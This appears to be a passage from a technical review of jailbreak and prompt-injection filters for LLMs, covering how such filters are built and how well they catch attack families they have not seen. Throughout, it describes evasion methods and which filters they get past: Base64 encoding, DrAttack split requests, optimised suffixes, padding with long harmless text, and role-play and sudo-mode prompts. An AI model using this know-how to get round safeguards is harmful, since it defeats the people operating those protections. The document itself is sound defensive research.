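Absolute distance also fails when a new attack lies close to stored safe prompts. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) studies the equivalent problem with images, where an input from outside the known classes is so close to one of them that the classifier accepts it with high confidence. The problem appeared across many methods that apply a threshold to a single score, and a stronger encoder (the network that produces the vectors) could make it worse. An attacker can also cause it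 deliberately. Enevoldsen and colleagues used full access to a classifier's internals to alter images from unknown categories so that they looked familiar to it. The AUROC for telling familiar from unknown categories fell from about 0.83 to 0.01, so the altered images nearly always looked more familiar than images from the known categories. An attacker can't adjust text as finely as pixels, but can surround a harmful request with ordinary text.

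### What embeddings record

An embedding mostly records what a text is about, and a new attack may differ from safe prompts in some other way. Ronchetti used the same kind of embedding vote for two tasks. The first was to recognise harmful subjects in long prompts from a content-moderation dataset, and the vote's AUROC averaged 0.785. The second was to decide whether a passage supported an answer about it. Supported and unsupported answers share a subject, and the AUROC stayed between about 0.46 and 0.56, close to chance, even on short inputs that the embedding model could process in full. The second task does not involve attacks, but some jailbreaks also depend on how the parts of a prompt fit together, as when a user splits a request into harmless-looking pieces.

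*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which covers a filter in commercial use at the security company Sangfor, makes a similar distinction. It uses the distance to the nearest training examples to look for harmful topics missing from the training data, but describes automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques as unreliable.

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on three kinds of attack. In its filter, a small embedding model converts each prompt into 384 numbers, and a trained classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. The filter blocks the prompt if that probability reaches 0.25. The classifier was trained on 13,000 harmful prompts from one collection and 13,000 benign ones.

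| Attack | Prompts | Caught at 0.25 | Mean estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with a meaningless optimised suffix | 60 | 100% | 0.79 |
| Request encoded in Base64, not decoded | 100 | 7% | 0.09 |
| Request encoded in Base64, decoded first | 100 | 100% | 0.63 |
| Request broken up inside a harmless template (DrAttack) | 60 | 0% | 0.05 |

The suffix left the harmful request in plain language, so the embedding still reflected its subject. Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, hid the subject from the embedding model, although many LLMs can decode it. The broken-up requests were also in plain language, but the research or teaching scenarios around them made them look harmless. Ahmed and colleagues used a trained classifier for these tests instead of a nearest-neighbour vote, but a vote would use the same 384 numbers and have the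 same difficulty if those numbers reflected little of the attack.

Filters that don't use fixed embeddings can have the same weakness. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), LlamaGuard-8B, an LLM fine-tuned to classify unsafe text, blocked 72 of 100 harmful prompts in plain language but only 12 when the same prompts were encoded in Base64.

To fix this, Reflex-Guard uses a program that looks for Base64 text, decodes it and adds the result to the prompt before the embedding step. The classifier then receives the harmful request in plain language, which resembles its training data. The program won't decode a different cipher, or a private code that the user explains to the model in the same prompt. A builder can add a decoder for each encoding they know about, but a zero-day prompt may use another one. Decoding also doesn't help with the broken-up requests, which contain no encoded text.

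A more general approach is to change what the filter compares. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents LADE, a one-sided match that uses the protected model's probabilities for the first token of an answer instead of the prompt's wording. The model runs only far enough to produce these probabilities. LADE keeps the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between harmful and benign requests, and blocks the prompt if its average distance to the five nearest harmful reference requests is small enough.

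LADE's references were ordinary harmful requests without a jailbreak, but Lee and colleagues report that it had the lowest or nearly the lowest average rate of harmful answers on all six models they tested, under five jailbreak methods. A disguised request can be worded differently from a plain one and still produce a similar first reaction in the model. This is good evidence that a filter can catch an attack family that is missing from its bank. But LADE passes anything far from its harmful references, so an attack that makes the model's first reaction look ordinary should get through.

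### Why long prompts are harder

A prompt can also be unfamiliar to the filter because of its length. Ronchetti gave kNNGuard its usual bank of 100 prompts, none over 256 tokens, and tested it on inputs of up to about 6,500 tokens. On content moderation, the AUROC of the hidden-state branch fell from 0.742 on short inputs to 0.554 on those over 1,000 tokens, averaged over two models. On checking answers against a passage, it fell from 0.994 to 0.556.

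He identifies three causes. First, hidden states change as the input gets longer. For the answer-checking task on Qwen3.5-4B, he compared the average vector of the supported answers in the short bank with the average for new supported answers. The cosine similarity was 0.840 for short inputs, 0.179 for medium inputs and 0.255 for long inputs. A long, harmless input therefore ends up far from the short, harmless examples it should match.

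Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a related problem in classifiers trained on hidden states to detect indirect injections. On the standard test, position in the conversation and text length alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without using the model. The trained classifiers also flagged most of the harmless conversations that matched an attack in everything except the injected text. A representation can therefore vary with length and position in ways easily confused with an attack.

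The second cause is that the embedding model processes only the first 256 tokens of an input. In the answer-checking task, this cut off the question and the answer in every long input. It did little damage in content moderation, because the harmful subject ran through the whole prompt, and the first, middle and last parts were about equally informative. But an attacker could still write several harmless pages and put the request at the end, where this embedding model would never process it.

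The third cause is dilution. kNNGuard compares only the last token's hidden states, and a single harmful sentence may barely change them when thousands of harmless tokens surround it.

Ronchetti tried several repairs, none of which required retraining. One was to mix short and long examples in a bank of the same size. Another was to keep a separate bank of 100 long examples and use it for any input over 256 tokens. To this second version he added an embedding model that accepts long texts, and then a method that scores the input at intervals of about 256 tokens and averages the two highest scores. The AUROCs for long moderation inputs, averaged over both models, were:

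| Version | Hidden states | Embeddings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short bank | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Mixed bank | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate long bank | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Separate long bank, new embedding model | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| The same, scored at intervals | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

The separate bank gave the best combined result and left the scores of short prompts unchanged. The mixed bank was almost as good on long inputs, but it lowered the combined AUROC for short ones by 0.019 on Qwen3.5-4B and 0.046 on Gemma-4-E4B-it. Scoring at intervals helped the hidden states most. The long-text embedding model, which should have solved the truncation problem, made the combined result worse. Ronchetti attributes this to the new model compressing texts of very different lengths into single vectors, whereas the old one at least compared texts of equal length.

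For long inputs in the answer-checking task, no version raised the hidden-state AUROC above 0.607. Scoring at intervals can't help much there, because the answer comes at the end, after the earlier hidden states.

The moderation repairs are worth having because they require few resources and an attacker can easily make a prompt longer. But they correct for a difference that Ronchetti had already identified, and they needed labelled examples of long prompts. The banks and the test inputs also came from the same datasets, so the gains don't show that the filter would recognise a new attack family.

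### Would a looser threshold help?

Ahmed and colleagues lowered Reflex-Guard's threshold so that it would flag more prompts, then tested it on the broken-up requests it had missed. It still caught none of them at a threshold of 0.07, but caught 33% at 0.06, 58% at 0.05, 75% at 0.04 and 100% at 0.03. The share of harmful prompts caught overall also rose, from 95.9% at 0.25 to 98.7% at 0.03.

Ahmed and colleagues report no false positives among 2,000 benign test prompts at a threshold of 0.03, but their other figures contradict this. At 0.25, the same classifier caught 95.9% of 2,568 harmful test prompts, and 95.2% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. That implies about 124 false positives (6%) among the 2,000 benign prompts, and lowering the threshold can't reduce that number. They also report that most of the broken-up requests scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would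 miss them. The threshold sweep is therefore weak evidence that the lower threshold is safe to use.

Even if the figures are reliable, Ahmed and colleagues could choose a threshold of 0.03 only because they had the attack's scores, which an operator doesn't have for an attack that hasn't arrived yet. They also suggest using the low threshold only when a prompt contains signs of this kind of attack, such as a research or teaching scenario. That limits false alarms but again relies on a list of known patterns.

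In a two-class vote, loosening the threshold doesn't single out unfamiliar prompts. To flag the distant prompt that scored 0.32, the operator must lower the threshold to 0.32, which also flags the prompt with the same mix of neighbours at a tenth of the distance. A one-sided match does take distance into account, but it gives more distant prompts lower scores, which makes unfamiliar attacks harder to catch. In the previous section's example, the unfamiliar prompt had a similarity of only 0.31 to the nearest attack. A threshold low enough to catch it would also block every safe prompt that even slightly resembles a stored attack.

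### Would a larger bank help?

Adding examples to the bank works well for the attack families they come from, because a new template from the same family is more likely to be close to a stored example when the bank covers several templates. A bigger bank also covers more harmful subjects, which helps with attacks that leave the subject visible.

A large reference bank can still miss many attacks. SALLIE had about 20,000 malicious examples and missed 39% of text jailbreaks on Phi-3.5. Ronchetti replaced half of the 100 prompts in the short bank with longer ones, which raised the combined AUROC on long moderation inputs from 0.721 to 0.876 without making the bank larger. Builders can do this only for gaps they already know about, and adding ten thousand more role-play prompts would do little to fill the others.

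Larger banks also have drawbacks. Jaiswal and colleagues note that searching them adds delay. In a one-sided match with a fixed threshold, a new attack example can only add to the prompts the filter flags, so it may increase false positives but can't reduce them. In a two-class vote, some safe examples added to correct false alarms may become the nearest neighbours of a new attack and help it pass.

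## Testing a filter on attack families it has not seen

To estimate how well a filter will detect attacks that nobody has invented yet, an evaluator can leave an existing attack family out of the filter's bank of known attacks and then test the filter on that family. This held-out family test gives a fair estimate only if no information about the family reaches the filter another way, such as through a reworded copy in the bank or a threshold adjusted after the test.

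### The procedure

1. Assign every attack prompt to a family. The evaluator can use a published scheme, such as the MLCommons taxonomy or the five categories of Wang and colleagues (manual, optimisation-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn), but must decide in advance what to do with prompts that fit two families.
2. Remove one family from everything the builder uses: the training data, the reference bank, and the validation examples for choosing settings such as k.
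3. Delete any remaining prompt that nearly duplicates a test prompt. Popular jailbreaks circulate in many edited copies, and someone may have filed one of them under another family. The evaluator should compare embeddings as well as the exact text, and read the closest pairs.
4. Fix the threshold with safe prompts only, before scoring any held-out attack.
5. Score the held-out attacks, together with safe prompts that played no part in the earlier steps. Record the true and false positive rates for this family alone.
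6. Put the family back, remove the next one, and start again from step 2. After covering every family, repeat the whole test with different random choices.

For step 4, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, define the threshold as a quantile of the scores of safe prompts:

τ = Q₁₋α {s(x) : x ∈ C}

C is a set of safe prompts, s(x) is the filter's score for prompt x, and α is the false positive rate the operator will accept. With 1,000 safe prompts and α = 1%, the threshold is set so that ten of them score above it. Tehabsim and colleagues recalculate the threshold whenever they change the detector's stored examples, because doing so also changes the scores of safe prompts. Choosing the threshold after seeing the attack scores, as Ahmed and colleagues did with Reflex-Guard, defeats the purpose of the test.

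A filter can have a high AUROC on an attack family and still miss every attack in it. Suppose that every attack in a family scores higher than 950 of 1,000 safe prompts and lower than the other 50. The AUROC is 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1% the threshold is above all of the attacks, so the filter catches none. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors on four LLMs and twelve jailbreak families, and found cases of high AUROC with a low detection rate. They recommend reporting the detection rate for each family at a stated low false positive rate, with AUROC as a supplement.

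Results for a single attack family can also be misleading. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares a genetic search, which repeatedly mutates prompts and keeps the best, with an LLM-driven attack. The genetic search got past one guard in only 3% of 300 attempts, so an evaluator who used only this search would have thought the guard nearly perfect. The LLM-driven attack succeeded in 19%, even though it tried a median of only 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. Against another safeguard, a prompt that primes the model to refuse, the genetic search did better, with a success rate of 75% compared with 7% for the LLM-driven attack.

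Repeating a test with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) covers ten held-out sources with five seeds each, or 50 configurations. But a new seed may change several things at once. In MTK, one of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, the seed determines the 1,600 stored prompts, the sample of attacks and the final classifier. They therefore ran a separate test in which they redrew only the stored prompts. Anyone testing a similarity filter needs the same kind of test to tell whether the score depends on which prompts happened to be stored.

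### Why a random split overstates performance

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle all the prompts, train on 80% and test on the rest. If an attack family has 50 prompts, about 40 end up in the training data and 10 in the test set, so the test mainly measures how well the filter recognises variants of attacks it was trained on.

Rewording the data can make this worse. Some builders enlarge a small dataset by translating prompts into another language and back, or by swapping in synonyms. If they do so before splitting the data, one version of a prompt can end up in the training set and another in the test set.

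A random split also puts prompts from the same dataset in both the training and test sets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 examples of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary text. After two closely related datasets were merged, six of the resulting 17 contained only malicious examples and five contained only benign ones. A classifier could therefore do well by learning that anything formatted like an email from one dataset is safe, without learning anything about attacks. A separate classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

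To measure the effect, he trained a probe, which is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states, and tested it in three ways:

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random splits, repeated five times | 0.996 |
| The datasets' own test sets, with their training sets in use | 0.997 |
| Each dataset held out whole in turn | 0.912 |

Across four LLMs, scores were 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on held-out datasets than on random splits. The gap was still 12.5 points on a group of five datasets that contained both classes, so single-class datasets do not fully explain it. Balancing the classes, reweighting examples and other standard remedies did not close the gap.

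Fomin also looked for the features responsible. He trained a classifier on features extracted from the hidden states and compared each feature's weight wⱼ with its weight after he had removed dataset i:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ without dataset i / wⱼ)

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the datasets and 0.2 without one of them, r is 0.1, so most of its usefulness came from that dataset. A negative r means the feature counted towards the opposite class without that dataset. By this measure, 28–44% of the most important features were shortcuts.

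A new dataset may contain familiar attacks in an unfamiliar format, and a new attack family from a familiar dataset may share its format and vocabulary with the attacks used in training. Fomin notes that TaskTracker, an earlier detector, was tested on new attack types, but only from the datasets that also supplied its training data. An evaluator with enough data should hold out the family and the source dataset together, and also report tests that hold out each one separately. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) similarly reports scores on familiar data separately from scores on obfuscated or otherwise shifted prompts.

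### Jailbreak types held out from a BERT classifier

The most encouraging results on unseen jailbreak types come from Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They fine-tuned BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. Their main sources contained 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts, nearly all from one collection. Because that collection supplied both kinds of prompt, the classifier had less chance to tell them apart by source than in Fomin's data.

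On random splits, repeated 30 times, the classifier caught 98.3% of jailbreaks on average. Hawkins and colleagues then withheld one type at a time and trained on the rest. They did this for the five types with enough examples:

| Held-out type | AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | 0.99 | 96% |
| Superior model | 1.00 | 100% |
| Sudo mode | 1.00 | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 0.99 | 96% |
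| Ethical appeal | 0.99 | 92% |

In a "sudo mode" prompt, the attacker claims to switch on a mode with unrestricted access, and in a "superior model" prompt, the attacker tells the LLM to behave as a more powerful model. Hawkins and colleagues group both with simulated jailbreaking under privilege escalation. They attribute the near-perfect scores to the fact that whenever they withheld one of the three types, the other two stayed in the training data.

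Ethical appeals, which offer a moral argument for breaking the rules, form a group of their own. The classifier missed 8% of them, compared with 1.7% of jailbreaks in the random splits. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that detectors are more likely to miss attacks with more distinct strategies. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on the result for ethical appeals. They didn't measure how distinct each type was, and the classifier caught simulated jailbreaking no more often than role-play, even though the training data included two types closely related to simulated jailbreaking.

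The labels are another weakness. Hawkins and colleagues labelled some jailbreaks by hand and trained further classifiers to label the rest, with an accuracy above 80% for every type. But accuracy is a poor measure for rare types. If 5% of prompts are ethical appeals, a classifier that never uses that label is 95% accurate. Any ethical appeal not labelled as one would stay in the training data and make the held-out test easier. A prompt could also have several labels, so some of the withheld ethical appeals may have included role-play, which the classifier being tested had learned to recognise.

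The types may also have had features in common despite their different names. Hawkins and colleagues extracted keywords and found that jailbreaks often mention OpenAI and refer to ethics or company policy. A classifier that learned this vocabulary from role-play prompts can use it to detect sudo-mode prompts too. The study covered only English and excluded jailbreaks made of random-looking strings, so its results don't apply to optimised suffixes and are weak evidence about encoded requests.

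### Tests with weaker results

An earlier study of hidden states, *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), had much less success with unseen attacks. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five open-weight models with up to about eight billion parameters. They trained probes to predict, from the hidden state at the prompt's last token, whether the jailbreak would succeed.

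When Kirch and colleagues trained their probes on all the attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. They then took the ten most successful methods and held each one out of training in turn. Accuracy on the unseen method was often worse than guessing, and the mean was typically below 70%, though accuracy was consistently higher on Mistral's model. The researchers attribute the failures to different methods exploiting different features of the model.

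Every method used the same requests, so the probes' training data already covered the harmful subjects, and unfamiliar subjects can't explain the failures. Worse-than-chance accuracy suggests that some features associated with success for the known methods were associated with failure for the new one.

However, these probes' task differed from a safety filter's. Every prompt in the experiment was an attempted attack, and the probes had to predict which would work. A filter should also flag failed attempts, and it may be able to do so from features that all the attempts share. The study is good evidence that successful jailbreaks have no single internal sign that these probes could find, but it doesn't show that filters in general will miss unseen methods.

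Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested filters more directly in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*. The IBM team compared 15 defences, including four classifiers it trained itself. It trained them on 80% of the prompts from one group of datasets, then tested them on the other 20% and on a second group of datasets not used in training. The false positive rates below are calculated from the reported recall and precision.

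| Classifier | Attacks caught, familiar datasets | Attacks caught, new datasets | Safe prompts flagged, familiar | Safe prompts flagged, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on single words | 61.8% | 39.6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

On the new datasets, BERT missed about three times as many attacks and flagged more than five times as many safe prompts. DeBERTa, a later model of a similar kind, kept most of its detection rate but had nearly the same increase in false alarms. Zizzo and colleagues would not have seen this increase if they had tested only on new attacks. The random forest missed 60% of the attacks in the new datasets but still had an AUROC of 0.951, so it ranked attacks above safe prompts well, but its threshold was much too high for these datasets.

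The benchmark also included a one-sided match, LangKit's injection detector, which caught 40.6% of attacks in the first group of datasets and 65.4% in the second. The second group includes well-known prompts from public websites, and some of them may be in LangKit's bank of stored jailbreaks. LangKit's developers haven't specified which jailbreaks they stored, so the higher rate doesn't show that the detector is better at catching new attacks.

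Even the four classifiers that Zizzo and colleagues trained were tested partly on a type of attack that was in their training data. One of the new test datasets consists of "Do Anything Now" prompts, a popular type of role-play jailbreak, and the training data included prompts from a study of that same type. The test set also had only 376 attacks, compared with 10,327 safe prompts. Its results are best read as an estimate of how a classifier performs on attacks from another source, including some of a type it was trained on.

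### AdvGuard's near-perfect score

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, report by far the best held-out result. Their system, AdvGuard, protects the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives an LLM, from users who try to extract it. They held out four attacks in turn:

| Held-out attack | How it produces queries | Attacks caught | False positives |
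|---|---|---|---|
| LeakAgent | An agent trained by reinforcement learning | 100% | 0% |
| PLeak | Automated search on substitute models | 99.9% | 0% |
| PromptFuzz | Mutation of existing prompts | 100% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | Repeated paraphrasing | 100% | 0% |

The mean detection rate is 99.98%, but AdvGuard classifies groups of related queries rather than single queries. A conventional filter first checks each query on its own. AdvGuard then turns the query into an embedding and links it to the most similar earlier query in the session if their similarity is above a threshold. Over time, these links connect related queries into groups. A statistical test selects groups whose similarities add up to an unusually high total, and a neural network decides whether each selected group is an attack.

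This network receives the strength and arrangement of the links, but not the text of the queries. New wording doesn't affect it as long as the attacker's queries still resemble one another. The held-out test also used whole groups of queries, about 2,000 per round, half of them attacks. The 99.98% is therefore the share of attack groups caught, which isn't directly comparable to the share of single prompts that BERT caught.

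The evidence suggests that detection carried over between the four attacks more because they behave similarly than because they all try to get at hidden instructions. Kirch and colleagues' attack methods also shared a goal, down to the same 300 requests, yet their probes did not carry over from one method to another. The comparison is imperfect because those probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, but it shows that a common goal isn't enough. The goals also don't have to match exactly. Nayan and colleagues say PromptFuzz was designed to test prompt injection, not specifically to reconstruct system prompts, yet AdvGuard caught all the PromptFuzz groups.

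Each of the four attacks sends many similar queries, which is the only property the network can measure. If a family is a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism, all four arguably belong to one family for AdvGuard, and three of them stayed in the training data each time. A stricter test would hold out attacks that extract the instructions in a single message, or through queries that don't resemble one another. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of attack are possible. Until a group contains 30 queries, AdvGuard relies on its conventional filter, which caught only 69% of attacks in their tests on conversations.

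The held-out test may also have been easy in other ways. When Nayan and colleagues mixed the same four attacks into streams of ordinary queries and held none out, AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of the attack queries and flagged up to 3.4% of safe ones. Unseen families should be harder to catch than known ones, so a higher score in the held-out test suggests that its groups were easier to classify than mixed traffic.

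AdvGuard is still a useful example for builders because it shows that a detector can handle very different wordings if it measures something the attacks can't easily do without. Attackers who need dozens of tries leave a pattern across their prompts that isn't visible in any single one. But the result doesn't show that filters can recognise unseen attacks in general.

### Common faults

The hardest mistake to avoid is leaving attacks closely related to the held-out type in the training data. Hawkins and colleagues could have held out all three types of privilege escalation together as well as one by one. If a filter catches 98% of one type when the other two are in the training data, but only 60% when all three are held out, an operator learns how much the other two contributed.

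Another mistake is to build a large attack set around a single request. Tehabsim and colleagues found this in the SAA family of the data released with MTK, where every prompt carried the same underlying request and differed mainly in the optimised suffix at the end. A similarity filter with that request in its bank could catch the whole family by matching the request, without detecting the attack itself.

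To correct this, Tehabsim and colleagues built SAA-850, which combines 850 different requests with the original template and suffixes. They also tested the requests without the suffixes, because a filter that flags them equally often without suffixes may be responding only to their harmful subjects. They reused the suffixes without optimising them again, so some may no longer get past a model's safety training. They interpret all their detection rates as the share of attack prompts detected, not the amount of harm prevented, because their manual audit found that the labels from two automatic graders didn't reliably track real harm.

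An evaluator can design the test to separate the effect of the attack method from that of the request. Applying every attack method to the same requests, as Kirch and colleagues did, keeps the subject constant while the method changes. Keeping some requests out of training, along with some attack methods, tests whether the filter can handle a new method and a new subject together. Putting harmless requests through the same attack templates shows whether the filter blocks anything in that format.

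Differences in writing between safe and harmful datasets are harder to remove. If the safe prompts are short questions from one website and the attacks are long role-play scripts from another, a filter can separate them by length. Holding out an attack family doesn't prevent this when the remaining attacks have the same length and style as the held-out ones. The evaluator needs safe prompts that match the attacks in length, format and source, including some that look alarming. The false positive rate on these prompts should be reported separately.

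Finally, many held-out families are too small to support the claims made about them. Suppose that a filter catches every one of n attacks. If the true miss rate is p and the attacks are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger samples this is close to 3/n.

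| Attacks tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The "Do Anything Now" collection in the IBM benchmark had only 18 prompts, so even a perfect score would leave a lot of uncertainty. Hawkins and colleagues don't give the number of prompts in each held-out test. The 95% confidence interval for their 8% miss rate on ethical appeals would be about 1% to 26% if they tested 25 prompts, and about 4% to 15% if they tested 100. Many of the differences between attack types in their table could be due to chance.

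The formula also assumes that the attacks' outcomes are independent. A thousand prompts from one template with different suffixes may all succeed or fail together, and an evaluator would then learn little more from them than from a handful. The number of distinct templates and requests is often a better guide to the strength of a result than the number of prompts.

### What a credible report must state

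- The taxonomy, the level at which the evaluator held families out, and which related families stayed in the data.
- How people or classifiers assigned the family labels, and how often the labels were wrong in a manual check.
- The source of every group of prompts, whether any source supplied only attacks or only safe prompts, and the method for removing near-duplicates.
- The safe prompts behind the threshold, and the false positive rate on different safe prompts.
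- For each family, the number of prompts, distinct requests and templates, the share caught, and a confidence interval.
- The variation between repeated runs, including runs with a different reference bank.
- Whether a "detected attack" is a single prompt, a conversation or a group of queries.

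## Scoring how typical a prompt is of ordinary use

A filter trained on known attacks can miss a new kind of attack, so some developers model safe use instead. They fit a one-class detector to safe prompts only, give each new prompt a typicality score that measures how well it fits the safe ones, and flag prompts that score low. Because the detector doesn't rely on examples of attacks, a new kind of attack is in principle no harder for it to detect than a known one.

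Scoring typicality works only if attacks differ from ordinary use in a way the detector measures and honest prompts don't. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 18 benchmarks with a system called T3. T3 missed 2% of the offensive posts in one test but more than half of the harmful requests in another.

### Typical does not mean most probable

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, because heads is likelier on every toss. But nearly every run contains about 600 heads, because there are vastly more sequences with about 600 heads than the single sequence with 1,000.

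Information theory makes this precise with the typical set. For n independent symbols from a source with entropy H, which is the average value of −ln p per symbol, a sequence is typical if

| −(1/n) ln p(x₁, …, xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

for a chosen small ε. The coin has an entropy of 0.673. A run of 1,000 heads gives 0.511, so it lies outside the typical set for any ε below 0.16, although no sequence is more probable.

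The same thing happens with points in a space of many dimensions. Take a point with 1,024 coordinates, each an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,024 squares that average 1 each:

r² = x₁² + … + x₁₀₂₄² ≈ 1,024, so r ≈ 32

The standard deviation of r is only about 0.7, so about 95% of points lie between 30.6 and 33.4 from the centre. The probability density is about 10²²² times higher at the centre than at a distance of 32, but the region near the centre has so little volume that practically no points fall there. A point at the centre is therefore atypical, but a detector that flags only low-density points would not flag it.

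Ganguly and colleagues found the same structure in the embeddings of 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions for AI assistants. The distribution of distances from the mean had the shape that theory predicts for 1,024 dimensions, and 90% of the prompts lay in a thin shell around the mean.

Distance from the centre is still a crude score, because it combines all directions and can hide a large change in one of them. Moving one coordinate from 0 to 5, which is five standard deviations, raises r² from about 1,024 to 1,049 and r from 32.0 to 32.4, or about half a standard deviation of r. An attack that changes only a few of the features in an embedding could therefore look typical.

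### Perplexity filters

The earliest typicality scores for prompts were perplexities, which a filter computes from the probability of each token given the ones before it:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

The exponent in perplexity is the same per-symbol quantity that defines the typical set. A perplexity filter usually flags only high values, but a full typicality test would also flag text that is too predictable, such as one phrase repeated hundreds of times.

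A ten-token request whose tokens each have a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. An attacker might append ten random-looking tokens with a probability of 1/50,000 each, which raises the perplexity to 1,000 and makes the attack easy to catch. But appending the same ten tokens to 190 ordinary ones raises the perplexity only from 20 to about 30. A filter can reduce this dilution by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately.

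Perplexity scoring is little help against an attack in fluent language, such as a role-play script, because its perplexity is ordinary throughout. Honest users also often send improbable text: program output, encoded data, lists of drug names, or a language that was rare in the scoring model's training data. T3 is meant to measure typicality by meaning instead of wording.

### How T3 scores a prompt

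T3 adapts a method that some of the same researchers first developed for images in *Forte* (2024). The developer converts every safe prompt into three embeddings, one each from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2, and scales each embedding to length 1. The next steps are the same for each model.

Around every reference prompt, T3 defines a ball with a radius equal to the distance to that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. The balls are small where safe prompts are common and large where they are rare. The new prompt gets a ball too, but its radius is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the same batch. Four features then describe how the new prompt and the m reference prompts overlap:

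| Feature | Value for a new prompt | Depends on other new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt is inside at least one reference ball, otherwise 0 | No |
| Density | Number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by k × m | No |
| Recall | Share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball | Yes |
| Coverage | 1 if at least one reference prompt is inside that ball, otherwise 0 | Yes |

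Suppose there are 1,000 reference prompts and k is 5. A new prompt that lies inside four reference balls has a precision of 1 and a density of 4/5,000 = 0.0008. If its own ball contains six reference prompts, its recall is 0.006 and its coverage is 1. Precision and coverage are thus yes-or-no versions of density and recall, respectively.

With three embedding models, each prompt has 12 features. To find out which values are normal, the developer splits the safe prompts in half, scores one half against the other, and fits a model to the results. Ganguly and colleagues tried two kinds of model. A Gaussian mixture treats the safe values as a blend of bell-shaped clusters and gives a prompt a high anomaly score if its features are improbable under that blend. A one-class SVM (support vector machine) finds a boundary around most of the safe examples and scores a prompt by which side of the boundary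 it falls on and how far away it is.

The main experiments used about 40,000 safe prompts. *Trust the Typical* lists three sources for them in its main text and states that the set contains no harmful or toxic examples. The appendix lists a fourth, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, which would supply a quarter of the prompts. Elsewhere in the paper, Ganguly and colleagues describe even the preferred responses in hh-rlhf as full of toxic content. If that dataset was in the safe set, some harmful requests may have counted as typical.

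### What the theorems prove

The first theorem gives the feature values to expect when the reference prompts and the n new prompts come from the same distribution. The expected recall is k/n, the expected density is 1/m, and precision approaches 1 as the reference set grows. The recall value follows from symmetry. A new prompt's distances to the other n − 1 new prompts and to one reference prompt are all distances to random prompts from the same distribution. The reference prompt is therefore equally likely to have any rank among these n prompts, so the chance that it is among the k nearest is k/n.

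The other results cover harmful prompts whose distribution differs from the safe one. If a share α of harmful prompts lies where safe prompts never occur, expected precision falls to 1 − α in the limit. If the two kinds occupy the same region but with different frequencies, coverage approaches

1 − E[exp(−λ k r(y))]

where λ is the ratio m/n, r(y) is the density of safe prompts at y divided by that of harmful ones, and the average is over harmful prompts. Coverage is highest when the two distributions are identical. With λ = 1 and k = 5, that maximum is 99.3%. Where safe prompts are only a fifth as common as harmful ones, coverage is 63.2%.

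These proofs assume that prompts are independent draws from fixed distributions, that both samples grow without limit, and that the density of safe prompts stays above some minimum throughout a bounded region. An attacker who adjusts a prompt after each refusal violates the first assumption. As for the second, 40,000 prompts are very few to fill a region with 1,024 dimensions.

The theorems also assume that harmful prompts have a different distribution, so they can't be evidence that real attacks do. Because the theorems concern averages over many prompts, a lower average coverage doesn't guarantee that T3 will flag any particular attack. Ganguly and colleagues therefore overstate one result when they describe it as "ensuring detection of targeted adversarial patterns".

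### What the error rates mean

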